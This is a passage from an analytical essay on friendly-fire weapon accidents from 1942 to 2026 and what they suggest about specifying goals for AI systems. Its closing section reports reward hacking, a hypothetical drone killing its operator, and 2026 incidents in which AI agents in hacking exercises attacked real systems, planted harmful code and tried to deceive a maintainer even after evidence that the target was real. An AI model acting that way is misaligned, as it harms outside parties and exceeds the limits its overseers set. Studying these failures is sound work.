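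Two jets' transponders would fail at the same time too rarely to matter here. Two tracks that did not reply were therefore either missiles or friendly jets whose replies Gettysburg was failing to display. An operator who thought the ship's IFF was working would conclude they were missiles, but one who had just reset it for the fifth time would have had good reason to call the carrier before firing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such clue, because the fault was probably in the aircraft.

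The rules in force that night made a missing reply more dangerous. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary, explains that ships under attack had to engage anything "not positively identified as friendly", with Mode 5 as the final check. If that is right, the group relied on the same assumption as Patriot in 2003, that friendly aircraft nearly always reply. The rule is defensible when missiles are arriving and IFF works, but it needed an exception for a ship whose IFF was failing, such as requiring the carrier's confirmation before firing at an unknown track.

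### Who decided to fire

According to Shukla, the decision involved the anti-aircraft warfare commander, the tactical action officer and the captain, who had the final say. The strike group worked by "command by negation", meaning a subordinate commander goes ahead unless a superior cancels the order. Gettysburg's crew announced by radio that they were engaging the track, and nobody cancelled the engagement. Shukla argues that this arrangement suits a force whose sensors and links are all working, and that commanders should have tightened control once they knew of the faults. But the strike group's staff did not know how bad Gettysburg's IFF was, because the crew had not reported the resets.

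The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also blamed sailors throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles the automation bias that Hawley found among Patriot crews, but Gettysburg's crew trusted a system that had given them very little information, and they treated the absence of a friendly label as informative.

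Poor preparation made that mistake easier. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had planned ten days of group training at sea before the deployment but cut it to two because it had too few tankers to refuel the ships. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike, and its crew had a few printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. When the carrier reassigned some of its returning strike jets to air defence, Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

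Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They also had the authority to prevent it, so this finding comes close to the definition of a supervision lapse. It is less clear that any one of them had all the information. The previous watch had seen the IFF fail, and the carrier's controllers knew that two jets were landing, but the captain apparently had neither fact in mind when he fired.

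The investigators thought he still had enough information, and "multiple data points" did suggest that the aircraft were friendly. Speed may have been one of them. The first jet was flying at 300 knots, about half the speed of an Exocet, but some cruise missiles are slower, so speed alone might not have been enough to identify it.

Their criticism that the admiral should have stopped the second shot is harder to accept in full, because that shot came about 40 seconds after the first. In that time somebody had to hear of the first launch, realise that the target was friendly and get an order to Gettysburg. The watch officer plainly failed by letting almost five minutes pass without ordering a halt, even though the call "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit. But even a much faster officer might have been too late to stop the second shot. The case for a lapse is stronger in the hours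 before, when there was time to report the IFF faults, tell the new watch about them and keep a list of who was still flying.

The accident was therefore caused by a sensor error that went uncorrected because of a lapse in supervision. Either working IFF or one radio call to the carrier would have prevented it.

### A fault across the fleet

Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board", affecting other types of ship as well as cruisers like Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

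The wider fault can be used to argue for or against blaming Gettysburg's crew. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and if they had the same defect without shooting down their own aircraft, Gettysburg's crew looks worse. But the other ships may have been lucky, as the Army was with Patriot in 1991. Gettysburg's problems may also have been more severe. The American Homefront Project (2025) reported that it was the first ship to deploy from a troubled programme to extend the life of old cruisers. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online says the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's system for working with other units early in the deployment. Without fault rates for the other ships, nobody outside the Navy can say which explanation is better.

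There had been at least one other close call. In February 2024, according to the same article, the crew of a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, and the missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Navy had much better evidence than the investigators of 2003. All four people in the two jets survived and described what they saw, and the sailors on watch could explain what they had believed. The Navy could therefore reconstruct who knew what, almost minute by minute. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the pilot died and the Patriot battalion reportedly had no working data recorders. The British inquiry into the Tornado disclosed more about the weapon system, including the finding that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Accounts of the Gettysburg report explain well why the jets had no friendly label but give less detail on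 what made them look like missiles.

The main similarity between the two investigations is that the people at the screens did not hear about a known fault. In 2003, word of Patriot's false tracks reportedly never got from Jordan to Kuwait. On Gettysburg, the news only had to pass from one watch to the next, but it did not, even with better equipment. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group.

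The Navy redacted so much that the remedies are hard to judge from outside, and it did not publish what discipline it imposed. The captain left the ship in January 2025, but The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure does not prove he was punished. Shukla reports that the group sharply cut its flying after the accident and tightened its rules for firing. Such rules reduce readiness somewhat, as the restrictions on Patriot did in 2003.

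### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced the same day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

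A country's air defences include its fighters, but many people took that phrase to mean a missile battery on the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the consensus explanation. It used the case to warn about AI in weapons but offered no evidence that AI or automation had played any part. The Wall Street Journal had already reported, citing three people familiar with the first reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets while drones were crossing into Kuwait. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm this. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* said that Air & Space Forces Magazine had heard a similar account from its own sources.

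Two outlets with separate sources are stronger evidence than one, though both sets of sources may have been repeating the same preliminary finding. The physical evidence also tends to support their account. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* describes one of the jets with its tail fins missing and fire at the rear, which is consistent with a missile from behind. A fighter chasing the F-15Es would probably hit them there, but a ground battery could also do so by firing at a jet that had already flown past.

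If the fighter shot down the jets, this was ordinary friendly fire rather than a case of automated air defence, because a pilot chose three targets, one after another, and was wrong each time. If a Patriot fired, the same questions apply as in 2003: how the computer classified the jets, which mode it was in, and whether anyone could have stopped it.

Neither version explains why IFF did not prevent the shootdowns. New Lines Magazine asked whether all three jets had failed to reply or whether the Kuwaitis had failed to recognise their replies. Three independent transponder failures are very unlikely. A shared cause is more plausible, such as a wrong code loaded into all three jets, a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment, or a pilot who fired without checking.

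None of this had been publicly resolved by late September. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service figures that attribute three of the campaign's four F-15E losses to friendly fire, and adds that the authorities had still not fully explained the misidentification. The fourth F-15E went down over Iran in April. Its pilot had also been in one of the jets shot down over Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

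### An F-16 and a new official term, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected, and an uncrewed boat helped with the rescue. Iranian officials soon said that another American aircraft had hit the jet. Two days later Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drone and missile launches in the area (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

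An unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16, according to *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Slayton notes that it was unclear whether anything had struck the jet. The investigation is still open. No published evidence shows what the other aircraft's sensors detected or how its crew identified the target, so there is no basis for blaming automation.

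On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for any "engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the justification that there is nothing friendly about such fire and that service members deserve accurate terminology.

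"Friendly fire" is an odd term, but it is more accurate in one respect than the newer "incorrect targeting" because it describes who was hit and by whom, and leaves the cause open. "Incorrect targeting" suggests a cause. It fits Gettysburg, whose crew chose the wrong targets, but not the sinking of the submarine Tang or the deaths at Lohatlha, which began with malfunctions. The Pentagon's existing phrase, "unintended engagement", is more neutral, though broader.

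## How the cases sort by cause

The table sorts 17 accidents between 1942 and 2024 in which a weapon hit its own side, or probably did. It omits near misses, such as those of Huáscar and U-198, and cases with too little evidence, such as U-869, Scorpion and the B-52 of 1991. It also omits probable cases of ordinary friendly fire, such as the F-15Es over Kuwait. "True" means that the sensor or instrument reading was accurate.

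| Case | Rule followed | Reading | Human role | Repairs that would have prevented the hit | Class | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trinidad, 1942 | Run straight on a set bearing | No seeker | Ship zigzagged across the path, unaware of the slow torpedo | Full speed; steering clear of the path | Execution | Good on the hit, poor on the fault |
| Gylfe, 1943 | Steer toward propeller noise below a ceiling | Apparently true | Aircraft ditched with the torpedo aboard | Homing only after deliberate release | Specification or execution | Weak, one account |
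| Biter, 1943 | Same | Apparently true | Aircraft stalled while landing | Same; jettison before landing | Specification or execution | Good on the hit, poor on the mechanism |
| Tullibee, 1944 | Run on a set bearing | No seeker, if an ordinary torpedo | Unknown | Working steering; anti-circular-run device | Execution, probably | Thin, one survivor |
| Tang, 1944 | Run straight ahead | No seeker | Crew had 20 seconds | Working steering; anti-circular-run device | Execution | Strong on the path, none on the part |
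| Worden, 1972 | Home on radar in a set band | True | Aircrew fired with a friendly ship in range | Ban on firing toward friendly ships; Worden's radars off | Specification, or ordinary friendly fire | Fair on the hit, poor on the aim |
| Musson, 1987 | Home on a ship, or fly a set course | Unknown | Organisers chose the missile's settings and course | Seeker off; course clear of ships | Unresolved | Good on the hit, poor on the guidance |
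| Iwo Jima, 1989 | Fire at fast, closing objects | True | Unclear who knew where the ship was | Empty sea behind the drone; ceasefire after first hit | Specification, probably; perhaps supervision | Fair |
| Missouri, 1991 | Same | True, or a false speed | Crew chose automatic mode in a war zone | Block on firing toward friendly ships | Specification or sensor | Weak, accounts conflict |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Same | True | Officer ordered fire too early | Waiting for the plane to pass; a radio call | Supervision and specification | Strong |
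| Bomb near Kandahar, 2001 | Fly to the coordinates given | True, but of the controller's own position | Controller read out the wrong position | Label on the screen; training; shared format | Specification | Fair, officials' summaries |
| Tornado, 2003 | Treat a matching track with no IFF reply as a missile | IFF reply missing | Crew had a minute and no outside check | Working IFF; narrower criteria | Sensor and specification | Strong |
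| F/A-18, 2003 | Fire at missiles once launchers are ready | False missile track | Officer did not realise the order would fire | No false track; separate command to fire | Sensor | Good, though accounts of the track differ |
| Lohatlha, 2007 | Hold a fixed direction | Not relevant | Crew resumed firing after a repair | Sound gear linkage; end-stops | Execution; perhaps supervision | Fair, full report unpublished |
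| Gaza Valley, 2014 | Bomb the chosen coordinates | Strobes invisible to the sensor | Report of a move did not get through | Suitable sensor; radio report; knowledge of the pod's limits | Sensor; perhaps supervision | Strong, though redacted |
| Konarak, 2020 | Home on a ship's radar return | True | One crew fired, or reported clear, too early | Waiting; a position check | Supervision | Thin, short official statements |
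| Gettysburg, 2024 | Engage tracks not identified as friendly | IFF replies missing | Watch did not pass on the fault; captain fired | Working IFF; a call to the carrier | Sensor and supervision | Strong, though redacted |

Only six of the 17 cases have a single cause: Trinidad, Tullibee, Tang, the bomb near Kandahar, the F/A-18 and Konarak. Three (Yūgiri, the Tornado and Gettysburg) have two well-supported causes, three have one and a possible second, and in the other five the evidence does not settle the cause. A single cause does not mean a single repair, as Tang shows. A case may also appear to have a single cause only because investigators published little. Iran's navy explained almost nothing about Konarak, whereas all three cases with two well-supported causes had official investigations whose findings reached the public.

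Among the 12 cases with at least a probable cause, specification errors, sensor errors and execution failures each appear four times, and supervision lapses three times. Three of the four execution failures involved wartime torpedoes. All four sensor errors date from 2003 or later, and in three of them the sensors missed a signal from a friendly unit, and the people or software involved treated its absence as a sign of an enemy.

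### Is a specification error only hindsight?

The definition of a specification error already excludes weapons that did not follow their rule. For weapons that did, we can still think of a better rule in hindsight, so it is fair to ask whether the designers knew of the missing condition, or could have foreseen it, while they could still change the rule.

The Tornado case passes this test easily because operational tests had already revealed Patriot's misclassifications. According to Hawley, developers kept pursuing technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence, while the basic problem remained. The Yūgiri case also passes. Officials expected the gun's programming to protect the towing plane, so somebody had thought of the danger.

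The other two cases are less clear. A designer could have foreseen that a receiver's battery might die while a controller was calculating a target, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The Phalanx's designers certainly knew that most bullets miss and keep flying, but they may reasonably have expected crews to keep the area behind a practice target empty. That would make the Iwo Jima case a weaker example of a specification error than the Tornado case.

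Calling a failure "foreseeable" can itself be a hindsight judgement. Charles Perrow (1981) makes this point in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, about the partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant in 1979. An engineer at the company that built the reactor had described the operators' mistake in a memo 19 months earlier, after a similar accident in Ohio, but the company did not warn its customers until after the meltdown. Perrow argues that the company's staff had treated the memo as one of many priorities: "Only in retrospect had they assigned the wrong priority." American nuclear plants were sending their regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, which would have taken one person a full working year to read at an hour each.

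A warning in a file is therefore weak evidence that designers should have acted. The evidence is stronger if the warning describes the same failure, is repeated, and reaches someone who can change the rule. Patriot's misclassifications meet the first two conditions and very probably the third, because the Army ran the tests.

### When the operator takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an accident on someone who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She notes that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

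One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed. A weapon that fires unless somebody objects can put its operator in the same position. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that a complacent or inattentive person in the loop provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

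The officer whom the Army's board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shootdown fits Elish's description well. Konarak may be another example. Elish expects misplaced blame soon after a highly publicised accident, and Iranian state television quickly pointed to the crew of the ship the missile hit, although another crew had fired it.

But some operators deserve the blame they get. Yūgiri's gunnery officer had clear weather, a radio and about 20 seconds, and the captain of Gettysburg could have called the carrier. Elish accepts that moral crumple zones do not form in every automated system. The counterexample Elish gives is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that delivered massive overdoses to patients in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer, but by then investigators had spent months on the case, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. Journalists can also blame a machine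 too quickly, as some did with the "computerised gun" at Lohatlha.

Leveson goes further than Elish. According to notes on one of her talks (*Nancy Leveson*, 2020), she holds that operator errors do not cause accidents at all, because accidents come from designs that make certain actions dangerous. This is sound advice for designers, but using it to sort cases would erase the difference between an officer who had 20 seconds and a clear view and one who had neither. The strict definition of a supervision lapse keeps that difference, provided that investigators check what each person knew.

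### The accidents that left no record

American or British forces fired 13 of the 17 weapons. The German T5 had one of the clearest design hazards in this history, but it is not in the table because no U-boat is known for certain to have sunk itself. Tang and Tullibee appear only because some of their men survived.

Secrecy removes other cases. New Lines Magazine said in March 2026 that the cause of the Kuwait shootdowns might not come out soon, and by late September it had not. Researchers also have trouble finding foreign cases. *Machine Failing* uses only American ones, partly because its author needed archives and people to interview.

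Official inquiries may also distort the mix of causes. According to *Machine Failing*, the boards that investigate military accidents consist mainly of operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so they tend not to examine the design process. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never names RCA, the company that built the ship's combat system. If other inquiries have the same bias, the table overcounts supervision lapses and undercounts specification errors.

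The table also includes only accidents. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, observes that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without checking the plants that had both and ran safely. Likewise, nobody has counted how often a ship with faulty IFF held its fire. The table is therefore good evidence that these mechanisms exist, but poor evidence of how common each one is.

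### Four explanations

Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anybody can stop it. In these systems, small faults that are harmless alone combine into something the operators cannot understand in time. The theory predicts that an inquiry will find several minor failures that combined in an unfamiliar way, and no warning that made sense beforehand. It also predicts that backup devices may make matters worse by adding complexity.

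The F/A-18 shootdown comes closest to a system accident, because it combined radar interference, an unusual launcher setting and an order that did more than the officer intended. Missouri may be another, because one ship's decoy apparently set off a second ship's gun. Most of the other cases do not fit, which is consistent with the theory, because *Accidents, Normal* describes system accidents as rare, and failures of single components as far more frequent and preventable. Tang's torpedo belongs with the component failures.

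A more optimistic school studies "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work for years with few disasters. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on aircraft carriers. The school attributes these organisations' safety to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, backups and respect for experienced people on the front line. If this school is right, accidents should cluster in units with inexperienced crews and poor communication, and other units should be able to use the same equipment safely. Gettysburg fits this pattern, since its crew had barely worked with the strike group and one watch did not tell the next about the IFF fault.

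Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that researchers who choose organisations for their good records cannot know which habits produced those records. The aircraft carriers were also at peace, so they could postpone a risky landing with little consequence. Rochlin and his co-authors, by contrast, considered flight operations at sea the most extreme activity their group had studied, in the least stable environment.

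One of the school's favourite examples, that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may stop a landing, shows why its lessons are hard to transfer to weapons. Leveson and colleagues point out that this rule works because sending a plane round again is almost always safe. For a crew that may be facing an incoming missile, holding fire could be fatal. The contrast is unusually clear in the Gettysburg accident, because both jets were returning to land on a carrier during a war.

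*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) also criticises the school's definition of high reliability. One of the school's founders proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it had avoided disaster on tens of thousands of occasions when disaster was possible. If each friendly flight counts as one occasion, the Patriot force of 2003 would qualify, because it shot down aircraft on only two of 41,000 flights.

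Nancy Leveson's systems approach starts from the difference between reliability and safety. A part is reliable if it meets its requirements, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected. Following its requirements, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early. Leveson also gives a military example in which a crew meant to fire a dummy missile, but the system found an antenna in the way and fired a live missile from another position instead.

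On this view, accidents happen when nothing enforces a needed constraint, so investigators should often find that every component worked as designed. That describes Yūgiri's gun and the bomb near Kandahar well. Another main point of the approach is that controllers act on a mental model of the system that can be out of date, as when Gettysburg's new watch thought the IFF was working. The approach's weakness is that almost any accident, including Tang's, can be attributed to a missing constraint if the analyst looks far enough, which brings back the problem of hindsight.

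The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers the fourth explanation in *Machine Failing*. He blames the waterfall method of software development, in which soldiers try the software too late. Confusing controls and known faults therefore remain, and dangers that users would have noticed go undetected. Ding's theory predicts that investigators will be able to trace an accident to a problem that was known or discoverable years before anyone fired.

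### How Ding tests his explanation

Ding compares the theories on four cases: Vincennes, the Patriot incidents of 2003, the collision of the destroyer John McCain in 2017, and the airlift from Kabul in 2021. He chose accidents that other scholars had treated as typical of the rival theories, which makes the test harder for his own theory. He looks for two kinds of evidence. One is a fault that came from the development process, did not add complexity and could not have been fixed by better training. The other is a sign that the development process created the complexity or the unprepared crews that his rivals blame.

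The Vincennes case is the best evidence. The crew reported that the airliner was descending toward them, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had used earlier systems in combat, had argued for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. RCA left it out, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings themselves. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

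Congress's auditors had also found that crews in Aegis tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot explain their criticism. In a rival account, the computer gave the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing, which would explain why the crew saw a descent. Ding replies that the system should at least have alerted operators to the change.

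Ding says his theory explains the known IFF and misclassification problems in the Patriot incidents, while Perrow's explains the false tracks. On the McCain, crews regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid changing the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision and found they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

In the Kabul case, by contrast, the US Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, which worked closely with users. When the rush of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This is encouraging but weak evidence because, as Ding acknowledges, it covers only 17 days and involves a scheduling tool rather than a weapon.

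A larger problem is that Ding has no comparison group. The waterfall method was standard in American military software, so it would appear in the history of almost any accident, and in that of systems that never had one. Ding's cases show convincingly how the method can leave a known danger in place. To show that it makes accidents more frequent, he would need accident rates for similar weapons that armed forces had bought in different ways. His theory also doesn't apply to Tang or Trinidad, whose torpedoes had no software.

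### What each safeguard costs

Public figures on how many enemy targets a safeguard lets escape are scarce, but the way each type loses targets is clear enough:

| Safeguard | Example | Enemy targets lost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint | Depth ceiling on the Mark 24 | U-boats that stay on the surface | A friend is outside the protected zone |
| Better identification | IFF | None, while it works | A friend's silence looks like an enemy's |
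| Human veto | Patriot launchers on standby | Those that arrive during the delay | The person lacks time or information |
| Operating rule | Air Force permission for every Patriot shot | Those that appear before permission does | Crews do not know the rule or cannot follow it |

Better identification seems the best remedy because, in principle, it protects friendly forces without preventing crews from engaging the enemy. But IFF can only confirm that a contact is friendly, so someone still has to decide whether to fire on one that doesn't reply, at the risk of either hitting a friend or letting an enemy through.

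Duplicating a safeguard works well against independent, random faults but does little against a design error that every copy shares, as when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the danger itself. A safeguard can also cause an accident, as at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, where a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

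The cost of a human veto depends on how many real targets there are. Suppose that a second look stops nine in ten mistaken Patriot engagements, but delays one in ten real ones until it is too late. These rates are invented. With the two mistakes and nine missiles of 2003:

aircraft saved = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

missiles let through = 9 × 0.1 = 0.9

With 900 missiles and the same two mistakes, the veto would still save 1.8 aircraft but let through 90 missiles, so a veto that makes sense in a small war could be disastrous in a large one.

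The effect of a delay also depends on when it begins. In 2026 the advocacy group ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The Phalanx usually fires when a missile is 2,000 yards away. If the five seconds began at that range, a missile covering 340 yards a second would be only 300 yards from the ship when they ended. If they began when the tracking radar took over, at 4,600 yards, they would end before the gun normally fires and would not delay it. ARI would exempt time-critical defences, which probably include the Phalanx and Patriot, so its rule would not cover some of the weapons with the worst records of hitting their own side.

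Five of the 17 accidents (Musson, Iwo Jima, Yūgiri, Lohatlha and Konarak) happened during training or exercises, when there was no enemy target to lose. A strict veto, a wide safety zone or a few minutes' wait would only have delayed those crews and made the training somewhat less realistic.

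## What the cases teach about specifying goals for AI systems

### Wiener, Samuel and the purpose put into a machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who gave one of the earliest warnings about badly specified goals, studied how to aim anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War with the engineer Julian Bigelow. A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be, and Wiener looked for ways to predict that position from the aircraft's path so far. He also concluded that engineers had to treat the gun's crew and its machinery as one system. Finding the fault in the 2001 bombing near Kandahar requires the same approach, because the GPS receiver and the bomb both worked as designed.

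Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that before people start a machine that acts too fast to interrupt, they need to check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just something that resembles it. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. He also pointed out that being able to stop a machine is useless if people don't find out in time that they need to. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in roughly that position.

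Wiener's evidence that machines could outdo their makers included an IBM checkers program that could beat its own programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel replied in the same journal that September that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

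The weapon cases support Samuel's account of how machines work and Wiener's account of why that is dangerous. Yūgiri's gun had no will and shot down a friendly aircraft because it did what its designers had built it to do. Tang's torpedo malfunctioned, a possibility Samuel allowed for. His reply does not answer Wiener's warning, because a machine can carry out the wrong instruction exactly. Samuel even endorsed Wiener's earlier remark that machines endanger us as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

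Samuel and Wiener disagreed more deeply about machines that learn. Samuel thought that these machines, too, only followed rules that someone had specified in advance. Wiener expected designers to lose their understanding of how such machines reach their conclusions.

Wiener returned to the subject in 1964, asking what happens when people can't easily tell friend from enemy and leave the decision to a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019). For Patriot and Gettysburg, one of those questions was whether an aircraft answered an IFF query, which was the wrong question to rely on once a transponder or a display had failed.

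### Weapon accidents in writing about AI

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists both Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Its entry on the Tornado, *Incident 444*, has the machine-chosen label "Lack of capability or robustness". The label fits the missing IFF reply, which Patriot could not handle. It fits the targeting criteria less well, because the Tornado met them exactly as written. The entry also assigns the battery to the US Air Force, although Patriot belongs to the Army.

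CSET used Patriot to illustrate automation bias, and Jeffrey Ding used it to criticise how the Pentagon buys software. Both uses are reasonable, but neither is mainly about what the targeting rule left out.

The best-known story of a weapon turning on its own side is hypothetical. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for refusing permission to attack. Hamilton soon said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is a good illustration of a badly designed score, but it is not evidence about any real drone. It also differs from the accidents since 1879, which happened because friendly forces were in the wrong place or because a sensor or a person mistook them for something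 else. No weapon in those accidents attacked friendly forces because they were preventing it from achieving its goal.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Hamilton's drone illustrates specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Reward hacking is a real and common form of this. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes tests may cheat the tests instead of writing code that works.

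In goal misgeneralisation, the stated goal may be good, but the system learns a different one in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a well-known case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right, which looks like the correct goal as long as the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In another case, software meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

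| | Stated goal | What the system does | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification gaming | Flawed | Meets it by a route nobody intended | Correct the goal |
| Goal misgeneralisation | May be sound | Pursues another goal that it learned | Change the training |
| Weapon with a specification error | Flawed | Meets it in the ordinary way | Correct the rule |

The weapons are closer to specification gaming, because the fault was in the rule people had written. But gaming involves some kind of search, in which the system finds a solution its designers overlooked. A T5 torpedo that homed on its own U-boat would be following the same rule it followed against an enemy ship. The Allies gamed the T5 by towing pipes that were noisier than a ship.

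Patriot's case partly resembles goal misgeneralisation. Engineers took the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built for nuclear war, and used it in airspace full of friendly aircraft. This change of setting was like moving the coin in the game. But Patriot's engineers could read the rule they were reusing, whereas the researchers who trained the game-playing program could not tell that it had learned a different goal from the one they intended until the coin was moved.

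### When correct information did not stop the model

Some incidents from 2026 involving AI agents allow a closer comparison. These agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, and developers test how dangerous they could be by giving them practice hacking exercises. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four occasions when its models broke into real systems during such exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the instructions listed which systems the models were allowed to attack.

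This looks at first like a sensor error, with a sound task and a false reading. Anthropic took much the same view in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it changed its mind after running experiments. Its researchers took the record of a run, changed one piece of information, and let the model continue from there many times, with another model simulating the responses of the outside world. No torpedo investigator could have run such an experiment, because nobody could fire Tang's last torpedo again with one part replaced.

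Better information helped the model Claude Opus 4.7. The model had found a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In its reasoning, it identified the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had put harmful code into a public software library during its exercise. When it was about to commit to this plan, it stated in its reasoning that the internet was real in about 11 per cent of runs, and in about 88 per cent when the signs of this were stronger. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs either way.

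The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. The model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four of these edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even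 with all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed.

| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
| --- | --- |
| Signs that the internet was real (Anthropic) | No clear change |
| One unambiguous line saying so, just before it acted (Anthropic) | Never used the original route; in 22% of runs, looked for a simulated one |
| Reminder of which systems were allowed, just before it acted (Anthropic) | Stopped in 90% of runs |
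| Same reminder, three steps earlier (Anthropic) | Stopped in 40% of runs |
| 16 corrections in the summary (AISI) | Attacked in every run |
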